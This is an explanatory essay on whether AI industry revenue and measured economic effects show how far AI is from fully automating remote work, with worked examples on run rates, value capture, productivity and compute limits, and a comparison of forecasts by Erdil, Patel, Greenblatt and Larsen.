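# AI revenue and measured economic impact as evidence of distance from full automation

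## What is the argument, and what do its measures measure?

Forecasters can judge how far artificial intelligence is from doing all human work using evidence such as test scores, the length of the tasks AI can finish and the computing power behind it. They can also use economic evidence, such as what customers pay for AI and any effect of AI visible in national statistics on output, hours and wages. The milestone in most of this debate is full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do every task of every job that a person could do from a computer, at a competitive cost.

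Test scores and economic data give very different impressions of how far AI is from full automation. By 2025 AI models were among the best in the world at competitive programming, as the forecaster Ege Erdil remarked in a recorded debate with Barnett at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Customers pay much less for AI than such feats might suggest. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of about $175 billion in annual revenue for the whole generative AI industry as of June 2026. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts the world's wage bill for jobs that people can do remotely at roughly $20 trillion a year, so AI revenue is less than one percent of those wages.

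### The inference in two forms

One version of the argument starts from the level of revenue:

1. Employers pay trillions of dollars a year for work that people can do from a computer.
2. If AI could do all of that work at a competitive cost, employers would buy it on a huge scale, and within a few years at most.
3. The companies selling it would keep enough of the value to bring their revenue into the trillions.
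4. AI revenue is nowhere near the trillions.
5. So AI cannot yet do all of that work.

This conclusion is weaker than it may look. It concerns AI as it is today, and somebody who expects full automation in three years can accept every line of it. To get from "not yet" to "not for decades" takes an argument from the trend:

1. AI revenue rises roughly in step with the amount of work AI can do.
2. Full automation of remote work corresponds to revenue of some known size, for instance the remote wage bill.
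3. Revenue will not grow faster than it has grown recently, and will probably slow down.
4. So full automation is at least as far off as the date on which revenue, at its recent pace, would reach that size.

The trend argument does not inherently favor long timelines. Erdil, who expects growth to slow, uses it to reach a median of about 20 years. You and Bye point out that if the leading companies kept tripling their revenue every year, they would match today's world economy in about six years, though they call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast.

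Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, are the best-known defenders of long timelines. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil put full automation of remote work around 2045 and Besiroglu somewhat sooner. Patel later argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the missing trillions in revenue point to missing capabilities. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, holds the short timelines that Erdil argues against, and has proposed a model that ties AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) draws on work by economists such as Paul David, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson to make the point that major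 technologies take a long time to show up in productivity, because firms have to reorganize around them first.

### Revenue, and the value behind it

Suppose a bookkeeping bureau bills $100,000 in July, $110,000 in August and $120,000 in September. Its recognized revenue for the quarter, the amount it books for a past period under accounting rules, is $330,000. Its annualized revenue, or run rate, is September's figure times twelve, which is $1.44 million. This is what the bureau would bill in a year if every month matched September, not money it has already received. For a growing firm, the run rate is higher than four times the latest quarter's revenue, which here is $1.32 million.

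AI companies do much the same with larger numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of both September and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its actual revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Four such quarters would make $40 billion. A reader who compares one company's run rate with another's recognized revenue can easily be off by 25%, even if the two companies earn the same amount.

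Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) traces the difference to whether a company regards itself as the principal in the deal, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, or as an agent. Both methods are legitimate, but they can produce very different totals. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that a widely reported $70 billion run rate for OpenAI and the company's own $50 billion figure described the same business. The larger figure was an attempt to match Anthropic's method. A source cited by Axios estimates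 that switching to OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's figure by only about 6 to 10 percent. The combined run rate of $105 billion that You and Bye give for the two companies in August 2026 adds a gross figure to a partly net one, as they acknowledge in a note. The difference matters little when revenue is compared with $20 trillion, but it can distort estimates of growth, since a switch to Anthropic's method would look like a 40 percent jump in OpenAI's sales.

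Even accurate revenue figures can leave out most of what a buyer gains. If the bureau now buys AI software for $12,000 a year and the software saves its staff 2,000 hours at $30 an hour, the software creates $60,000 of value in saved wages. The seller collects $12,000 of that, so its share, called value capture, is 20 percent. Only the $12,000 appears in AI revenue. Low revenue might therefore mean that AI does little useful work, or that it does a lot but sells at a low price.

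Competition pushes AI prices down, and a price cut lowers revenue without reducing the work the AI does. In his conversation with Ho for Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell observed that language model developers have little protection from rivals, because customers quickly switch to whichever model is better. Some of the effect is visible in Anthropic's accounts. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, even as higher usage pushed the total up.

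Revenue can also make full automation look closer than it is. Patel suggested to Erdil and Besiroglu that a system worth $100 billion in producer surplus must be accomplishing somebody's goals. Erdil answered that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, and nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the world economy. (Producer surplus differs from revenue because it is what a seller receives beyond the cost of supplying the product. Anthropic's $17 billion of third-quarter revenue came with $17.5 billion of operating expenses.) Large sales show that a product is useful, but whether it can replace workers across the board depends on what buyers are using it for.

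### From one firm to national statistics

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use. One way to calculate it is to add up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. The table compares an ordinary year at the bureau before AI with a year using AI, assuming the bureau keeps the same clients at the same fees and cuts the hours it no longer needs.

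| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Purchases from other firms | $200,000 | $212,000 |
| Value added | $1,000,000 | $988,000 |
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Labor productivity (value added per hour) | $50.00 | $54.89 |
| Wages | $600,000 | $540,000 |
| Labor share (wages as part of value added) | 60% | 54.7% |

The bureau's contribution to GDP has fallen by $12,000, which now counts as value added at the software company and its suppliers. If all these businesses are in the same country, total GDP has not changed. It will rise once the 2,000 freed hours go to other work, whether the bureau takes on more shops or the workers find other jobs. An AI tool can therefore save a great deal of labor and, for some time, have no effect on GDP.

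Labor productivity, output per hour worked, reacts at once and rises by almost 10 percent. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is more demanding. It is the growth left over after one has counted the growth of both labor and capital, and economists usually regard it as the best stand-in for technological progress. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, which Sytsma treats as a component of their own, the calculation is:

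TFP growth = output growth − (labor share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

The bureau's output fell 1.2 percent, its hours fell 10 percent and its capital did not change. With a labor share of 0.6, TFP growth is −1.2 + 6, or 4.8 percent. Suppose the bureau had instead saved those hours by buying machines that enlarged its capital by 15 percent, with output unchanged. Labor productivity would have risen 11 percent, but TFP growth would have been 0 + 6 − 6, or zero, because the extra machines account for the whole gain. Economists call this capital deepening. The distinction matters for AI because a boom in data centers can raise labor productivity through investment alone, before anybody has learned to do more with the same resources.

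The labor share, the fraction of output paid to workers as compensation, seems the most direct measure of automation, but it is also the slowest to change. Erdil notes that extrapolating the US labor share would put full automation a century or more away, a forecast he does not believe. He prefers to use revenue, but his example shows how much the forecast depends on the series chosen.

All these statistics can miss some of AI's benefits. Many people use chatbots without paying, and as Sytsma explains, GDP largely leaves out the benefit of free services. New products are an even harder problem. Trammell asks his listeners to imagine an economy in which horses are the only good. Any natural index of consumption would double whenever the number of horses doubled, so it could rise without limit. Yet there may be no number of horses for which a modern American would trade a modern standard of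 living. A single number cannot rank both increases in old goods and the arrival of new ones. If AI's main benefit turned out to be new goods, growth in real GDP could be a poor guide to what had changed.

### Chips, models and applications

News reports give figures for AI revenue ranging from tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because the figures come from different points in the same supply chain. Suppose the bureau's $12,000 goes to the maker of a bookkeeping app. The app maker pays $6,000 of it to the company whose model the app uses, the model company spends $4,000 of that on computing, and the data center's owner spends $3,000 on chips. The four companies' sales total $25,000, although the bureau spent only $12,000. You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion for the whole industry, which is meant to exclude such double counting.

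Chip sales also differ from the rest in timing and coverage. A data center buys chips to serve customers for years, so the purchase reflects expected as well as present demand. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals some 13 years of sales at its third-quarter pace. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so chip sales cover many companies besides those whose revenue makes the headlines. Erdil counts that breadth as an advantage and bases his extrapolation on the sales of the chipmaker Nvidia, which also has to publish its accounts every quarter. The drawback is that his threshold, the remote wage bill, is what employers pay for finished work, while a chipmaker receives only part of what employers spend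 on AI.

### How strong is the evidence?

On the far view, full automation of remote work is 20 or more years away; on the near view, it will come within five. AI revenue in 2026 is well below a trillion dollars a year. This supports the far view only to the extent that it would be more surprising if the near view were true. The likelihood ratio measures that support by dividing the probability of such low revenue on one view by its probability on the other.

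On the far view that is just what one would expect, so give it a probability of 0.9. On the near view it is less expected but hardly strange. AI might still lack a few abilities that every job needs, firms might be slow to adopt it, or sellers might be capturing little of the value. Say 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The rule for updating is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.6)

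Someone who began at even odds ends at 60:40 in favor of the far view, a modest shift for a fact that can sound decisive. Someone who began at 80:20 for the near view would still favor it, at about 73:27. If the 0.6 were 0.1 instead, even odds would become 90:10 for the far view.

The dispute is over how far apart those two probabilities are, and it depends little on whether AI is impressive. Patel's argument against using slow adoption as an excuse would lower the 0.6. The economists' histories of slow diffusion raise it, as does the possibility that AI's economic effects will stay small until the last missing ability arrives.

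The same arithmetic applies to evidence that full automation is near. In November 2023 Erdil expected that the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By the time he spoke with Barnett, he thought 2028 or 2029 more likely, and he had cut his estimate for AI able to do any remote job from about 40 years to about 30, though his essay gives about 20. He said the revenue surprise was probably the most informative development of the period for him, and a more objective one than progress in mathematics. Besiroglu told Patel that OpenAI had perhaps a 40 percent chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, and that reaching it would not change his view much, whereas reaching $500 billion would.

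Separate pieces of economic evidence can't simply be added up, because they may share a cause. Suppose the near view is right and revenue is low because adoption is slow. Slow adoption would also hold productivity down, so anyone who knew about the revenue should already have expected flat productivity, and observing it adds very little. If low revenue and flat productivity each have a ratio of 1.5, multiplying them to get 2.25 would therefore overstate the combined evidence.

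## Why would AI near human level already be earning trillions?

Patel gave his version of the argument from the level of revenue on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025. Knowledge workers, the people who work mainly with information, together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel thinks firms would quickly start paying trillions for AI that could do their work, since it would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. By his count, AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, and he blamed missing capabilities. His bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can fully automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which is slightly lower than full automation of remote work.

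### Checking the count

Patel's four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000, but the real gap was closer to 1,000. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for the year and Anthropic projected $4.7 billion, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion by the start of 2026. If knowledge workers earned 10,000 times that, their wages would total $300 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces. Comparing Anthropic's 2025 revenue alone with wages of $47 trillion does give Patel's number, but he was writing about AI companies in general.

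Revenue has since grown a lot. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's was still about $50 billion a month later. The table compares these figures with Erdil's $20 trillion estimate of the world's remote wages. The combined totals again mix gross and partly net revenue.

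| Revenue | Amount | Remote wages ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025, as projected that autumn | $17.7 billion | about 1,130 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, run rate at the start of 2026 | $30 billion | about 670 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, run rate in autumn 2026 | $131 billion | about 150 |
| Whole generative AI industry, run rate in August 2026 | nearly $200 billion | about 100 |

Patel's mistake does not invalidate his argument, because AI that earns a thousandth of what remote workers are paid is still far from replacing them all. How quickly the gap closed is a bigger problem for him. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on getting models to learn from experience, and that the models would then start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. The industry has nearly reached that level three years early, and Patel still thinks the models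 lack basic learning abilities. So revenue can grow a lot without the ability that a forecaster expects it to depend on.

### What Patel thinks is missing

Patel mainly objects that models do not learn on the job. A new employee learns how a firm works, which clients are difficult and what the boss expects, and becomes more useful every month. Patel sees no reliable and efficient way for AI to do the same. Developers instead build skills into a model before they release it. Specialist companies sell them practice environments in which the model learns tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial spreadsheet in Excel. Patel points out that people do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might need.

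Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that they could, but doubts that it would pay. If the task takes the biologist 50 hours a year, worth $2,500, and training a model for that laboratory's way of preparing slides costs $30,000, the laboratory will keep using the biologist, who learned the task while learning the rest of the job. The model might not work at the next laboratory, which prepares its slides differently. Patel thinks most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day.

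This would explain why AI models can score high on tests while earning little revenue. A test question usually includes everything needed to answer it, and developers can prepare a model for questions of that type. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to the billions of dollars developers spend on experts to write questions and sample answers in the fields the benchmarks cover. An employer who wants to replace a worker also needs the parts of the job that such questions don't cover. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel reported having spent perhaps more than a hundred hours on small AI tools for producing his show. He argued that large companies had changed so little because the models lacked necessary abilities, not because managers were stodgy.

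According to a fuller text of the December essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, a small number of very good people create a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so a model that matches the median worker is worth less than a count of the workers it could replace would suggest. By the same reasoning, the effect could be explosive once models match the best workers.

Patel said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. If revenue is the measure of usefulness, the second claim was no longer true in 2026. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had together passed $100 billion, the top of the range that Erdil had once thought might take ten years to reach. Models have improved less clearly in Patel's stricter sense of usefulness, the ability to replace an employee. *What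 the hell happened with AI timelines in 2026?*, a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that AI revenue exploded but that AI still struggles to run a business.

### What Patel changed his mind about

In December 2025 Patel expected AGI within a decade or two. He found it very implausible that an automated AI researcher without a child's learning abilities would work out how to build AGI. By November 2026 he had largely abandoned that objection. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

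Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Models had gone from failing high school competition problems to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, without showing any talent for posing deep questions themselves. Patel thinks AI research suits them even better, because a researcher can measure directly whether a change makes training more efficient and doesn't need a new theory to explain it. He also cites a study by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. METR found that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

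Patel still thinks low revenue reflects missing abilities, but he no longer infers that those abilities are far off. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he replied to a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. He said that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. If a system that is poor at most jobs can automate AI research, revenue might stay modest until shortly before AI can do everything else.

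### How much of the value would sellers collect?

Patel's argument also assumes that AI able to do the work would bring in something like the workers' wages. Suppose an AI system is a perfect substitute for 10 million office workers who each earn $100,000 a year. Their combined wages are $1 trillion, and the seller's revenue depends on the price:

| Price as a share of the wage | Price per AI worker per year | Revenue | Left with the buyers |
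|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| 50% | $50,000 | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| 100% | $100,000 | $1 trillion | nothing |

The AI does the same work in every row. A company with no rivals could charge close to the full wage, but several companies with equally good systems would undercut one another until the price approached the cost of running the systems. The wage would also fall below $100,000, because 10 million extra workers would push down the pay of the people they compete with.

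The cost of computing limits how low the price could go. Figures from an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, allow a rough estimate. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said AI computing usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of power. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), suggested as an aid to intuition that a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, might run about a million AI office workers. Each would then use one kilowatt and cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year in computing. At 10 percent of the wage, the seller would barely cover that cost, if at all, so competition could not hold the price much lower for long.

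This sets a minimum for revenue. If AI did all the work behind Erdil's $20 trillion and sold at 10 to 15 percent of the wage, it would bring in $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year. If the industry's present revenue of nearly $200 billion paid for all that work, AI would be selling for about 1 percent of the wage, or $1,000 a year for a $100,000 worker. That is at most a tenth of the computing cost on these figures. The weak point is the guess of a million workers per gigawatt. If each AI worker needed a tenth of that power or less, fierce competition could hide full automation from anyone who looked only at revenue, though firms would probably respond to such a low price by buying much more work than they do now. Full automation would also be hard to miss in employment data.

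Prices in 2026 were well above computing costs. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, which normally cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. A year earlier, the model companies had been selling at a loss. Owners of computing capacity have begun to take some of the margin. Patel described SpaceX leasing capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Such deals change how suppliers divide customers' money without changing how much customers pay.

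Dylan Patel believes that most of the value AI creates is consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. His examples are Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast and uses AI models to make money in the markets, and Meta, which uses them to improve its advertising and keep people on its apps longer. He did not estimate the total gains. With industry revenue of $200 billion, the surplus would be $200 billion if buyers kept half the value and $1.8 trillion if they kept 90 percent. They would have to keep 99 percent for the total value, including revenue, to reach $20 trillion.

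Competition also makes a single company's sales a poor guide to what AI can do. OpenAI's run rate in November was about 20 percent below the company's own expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Early testers had complained about its newest model, and Google was gaining market share. Customers who switch from OpenAI to Google lower OpenAI's revenue without using any less AI.

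### How many AI workers could run?

A perfect substitute for an office worker can earn a lot only if there are enough chips to run many copies of it. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than five gigawatts of computing by the end of 2026. He said the companies use about 40 percent of their computing for inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers, and the rest for research and training. The two companies together would therefore have about four gigawatts for inference. At a million workers per gigawatt:

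4 gigawatts × 1 million workers × $100,000 = $400 billion a year

So if both companies had a perfect substitute for any office worker today and charged a full human wage for it, they would earn about $400 billion, which is three times their present revenue but only 2 percent of the remote wage bill. Even with AI that fully met Patel's standard, they could not earn trillions unless they found more computing power or used less of it for each AI worker. If an AI worker needed ten kilowatts instead of one, the total would fall to $40 billion, less than either company earns now. Patel found $100 billion per gigawatt surprisingly low and thought full AGI would bring in many hundreds of billions.

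Computing already appears to be scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It would have had no reason to buy that computing if it had idle machines.

But the ceiling is much higher for the whole world. Dylan Patel's forecasts imply roughly 80 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide at the end of 2026, enough on the same assumption for 80 million AI workers earning $8 trillion. Much of that computing is now used for other things, such as choosing advertisements, but its owners would have a strong incentive to rent it to a company that could turn each gigawatt into $100 billion of office work. They could not do so immediately, because customers usually sign contracts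 for computing well before it is built. A shortage could therefore keep revenue from a perfect substitute low for a while, but probably not for many years.

The limit set by chip supply is also rising quickly. Dylan Patel agreed that world capacity would pass 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and newer chips do several times as much work per watt. Even without that improvement, 200 gigawatts could run 200 million AI workers. At $100,000 each, their wages would total $20 trillion, the same as Erdil's figure for all remote work. If AI revenue is still a few hundred billion dollars by then, a chip shortage will be a much weaker explanation.

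AI companies can also choose to earn less now. Dylan Patel expects them to give a growing share of their computing to research because they think better models will be worth more than present sales. Dwarkesh Patel considered a company with 20 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2027 that moves a tenth of it from serving customers to training. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, the company would give up $200 billion a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together. Dylan Patel also noted in August 2026 that both companies were holding back their best models, partly for safety reasons.

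### What low revenue rules out

The AI industry's revenue is strong evidence against the claim that AI on the market in 2026 could do any remote job, cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year to run and had enough chips behind it to replace everyone. Even if competition held its price down to cost, such AI would earn at least ten times what the whole industry earns now.

With enough computing power for only four million copies, a perfect substitute for office workers would bring in between $40 billion, if priced at the lower estimate of its running cost, and $400 billion, if priced at a full human wage. The $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from today's models falls inside that range. Revenue alone therefore doesn't prove that the models are worse than office workers. Patel's failed attempts to get them to do his staff's work are better evidence of that.

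An AI worker that cost $150,000 a year to run might earn almost nothing, because most employers would rather pay a person $100,000 for the same work. It would not yet count as full automation of remote work, but its cost would only have to fall by a third to match the human wage, and its low sales until then would not have shown how close it was.

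## When would revenue growth reach the scale of all remote work?

Erdil based his April 2025 forecast on his estimate that wages for remote work worldwide total $20 trillion a year. He began with the United States, where workers receive about 60 percent of GDP. A 2020 paper by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, which puts US remote wages at about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries, so Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion, using his own judgment for the size of the cut.

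He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach the same size. Nvidia was selling at an annualized rate of about $157 billion at the time, so it had seven doublings to go:

$157 billion × 2⁷ ≈ $20 trillion

At one doubling a year, that takes seven years. Erdil's own extrapolation gave seven to eight years, or 2032 to 2033.

### How a slowdown turns years into decades

Erdil did not expect Nvidia's revenue to keep doubling every year. Since early 2023, its annualized revenue had grown roughly linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, $80 billion a year, Nvidia would need almost 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considered this far too pessimistic and settled on a path between linear growth and annual doubling, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles.

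If the first doubling takes a year and growth then slows by 30 percent, the second takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 years. The third takes 1.43 times as long again. All seven add up to:

1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 ≈ 26 years

The last two doublings take more than half of the total. The table repeats the sum for other rates of slowdown.

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Length of the seventh doubling | Total | Date reached |
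|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 7 years | 2032 |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 10 years | 2035 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 years | 2040 |
| 30% | 8.5 years | 26 years | 2051 |
| 50% | 64 years | 127 years | 2152 |

Linear growth corresponds to the bottom row, since adding the same amount every year halves the growth rate with each doubling. The row gives 127 years instead of 250 because it assumes the first doubling takes one year, while Nvidia, adding $80 billion a year, would have needed almost two.

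The 30 percent row also depends on how the growth rate is defined. If the 30 percent reduction applies to the yearly percentage increase, so that it goes from 100 percent to 70 to 49 and so on, the total falls from 26 years to about 20, which happens to be Erdil's median for full automation of remote work.

Erdil's estimate depends on the size of the slowdown, though he wrote that the exact figure of 30 percent was not essential because any slowdown at all would put full automation decades away. In the table, a slowdown of 10 percent per doubling adds only three years, and it takes a slowdown of about 25 percent to reach a total of 20 years. Without a fairly strong slowdown, his method gives a date in the 2030s.

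### Why expect growth to slow?

Erdil's main precedent is the internet. The combined revenue of the world's internet companies rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. After the dotcom boom, growth became ten times slower. Combined revenue is now less than $10 trillion, and Erdil counts at most two doublings since 2000 after adjusting for inflation.

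The history of internet revenue is good evidence that a technology can spread everywhere and still stop growing explosively. It is weaker evidence for Erdil's rule that growth slows gradually, by 30 percent per doubling. Internet revenue grew without slowing for ten doublings, then almost stopped growing. Erdil's rule, applied in 1995 when revenue was perhaps $30 billion, would have predicted roughly a third of the companies' actual revenue in 2000. The internet's history therefore gives little help in judging when AI revenue will stop growing explosively.

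The growth records of individual companies also point to a slowdown. Epoch AI found seven US companies over a fifty-year period that had grown from about $10 billion in yearly revenue to $100 billion in less than a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and the median company grew about 30 percent a year along the way. Outside the US, TikTok's owner ByteDance took five years. Apart from Nvidia, the only companies found to have more than doubled their revenue in a year, starting from above $10 billion, were Gilead Sciences, with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy, during a spike in natural gas prices. Both companies' revenue leveled off and fell over the next two years.

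Josh You, commenting on Schubert (2026), *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, quoted data from the investor ICONIQ that allow a rough check on Erdil's 30 percent. Among fast-growing software companies with more than $50 million in revenue, growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half with every doubling of revenue, so Erdil's assumption is slightly generous by the standards of these companies. If Nvidia's growth rate fell by a third with every doubling, it would take 32 years to reach $20 trillion.

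But AI companies have not grown like ordinary software companies. According to investor reporting cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI budgeted for revenue growth of roughly 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic projected at most fourfold growth. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about ninefold in the first ten months of the year. A leaked projection had put its 2029 revenue at around $150 billion, and by October 2026 its run rate was already more than half that.

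Schubert argues that the burden of proof has moved to those who predict a dramatic slowdown. He also thinks claims of hype apply better to what investors pay for AI companies than to what customers pay for AI, since people who use a product every day are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value. This is a fair answer to the charge that the revenue is not real, but it is not evidence of how many more customers there are or how much more each will spend.

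You and Bye suggest that the answer depends on whether growth comes from better models or from wider adoption of existing ones. A product that stays the same runs out of new customers after a few years. But if each new generation of models can do work that the last could not, each may bring its own wave of adoption, and revenue can keep growing for as long as the models improve. You and Bye cite ChatGPT as an example of growth slowing after a jump. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then only threefold in 2024. The surge that began with coding agents in late 2025 could slow in the same way unless models soon become good enough for another large class of work.

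The supply of chips could also slow revenue growth. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the world's data centers held a few million H100 equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and that AI revenue was about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent. That amount had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had become much better. If it stays constant, revenue can grow only as fast as the stock of chips. For revenue to grow faster, AI companies would have to use a larger share of their chips to serve customers or earn more from each chip used that way.

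Erdil thinks AI will eventually cause explosive economic growth, as automated firms reinvest their output in more chips, factories and research. He expects this to begin only once AI has automated much of the economy, because he doubts that AI could speed itself up much through better software alone. He therefore expects revenue growth to slow before anything can push it up again. He gave full automation of remote work within ten years a probability of about 30 percent, because revenue would imply that timeline if growth did not slow.

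His median of 20 years also rests on a comparison of computer chips with human brains. He expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computing as the brains of the workers it replaces. He estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives about 8 × 10²⁴ for all the brains in the world, or about 2,000 times what Nvidia's data center chips could do at the end of 2024. If chips keep getting cheaper at their recent pace, spending $10 trillion a year on computing would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains in 20 years. This estimate partly depends on the revenue forecast, because an industry with slow revenue growth could not spend $10 trillion a year.

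### Short timelines from the same method

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, answered Erdil with an extrapolation of his own. AI companies had an annualized revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, and it was tripling every year. Greenblatt accepted that full automation of remote work would be worth about $20 trillion a year, but guessed that AI companies would capture only 10 percent of the value. They would therefore need $2 trillion in revenue, a hundred times what they had:

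$20 billion × 3⁴·² ≈ $2 trillion

If revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the scale of all remote work in a little over four years, in late 2029. That rate is close to recent growth. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, or 3.2 times a year.

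Greenblatt had little confidence in this result. He gave revenue about a 30 percent chance of growing at least that fast until it reached $2 trillion, and concluded that timelines of less than four years were quite plausible but not more likely than not. In a similar exercise, he estimated when AI would account for a fifth of US GDP, about $6 trillion. If AI adds ten times its revenue to GDP, this requires $600 billion of US revenue, which the trend reaches in 2029. If it adds only three to five times its revenue, the date is about a year later.

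Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a bolder extrapolation from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood near $10 billion at the end of 2025. He guessed that the leading AI company's annual revenue would be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrives. He chose the upper limit because a company with revenue near a tenth of world output would probably belong to an AI industry that made up about half the world economy or more. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.

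Larsen's milestone is easier to reach than full automation of remote work. He defines AGI as AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the people would. He doubts that tenfold growth will last, and the dates depend heavily on the growth rate. If Anthropic's revenue only tripled every year from the end of 2025, it would pass $100 billion in early 2028 and $10 trillion in spring 2032.

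Tenfold growth is also hard to sustain with the chips available. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic's computing power triples each year. For revenue to grow tenfold in a year, each unit of computing must then bring in about 3.3 times as much. After three years, each unit would have to bring in 37 times what it did at the start. The company can get some of the increase by moving chips from research to serving customers, but only until it runs out of research chips.

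The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a quick extrapolation in which revenue starts at $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold each year, and reaches $100 trillion, close to the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gave this some weight but preferred to extrapolate AI's abilities, because revenue trends change often and nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to AGI.

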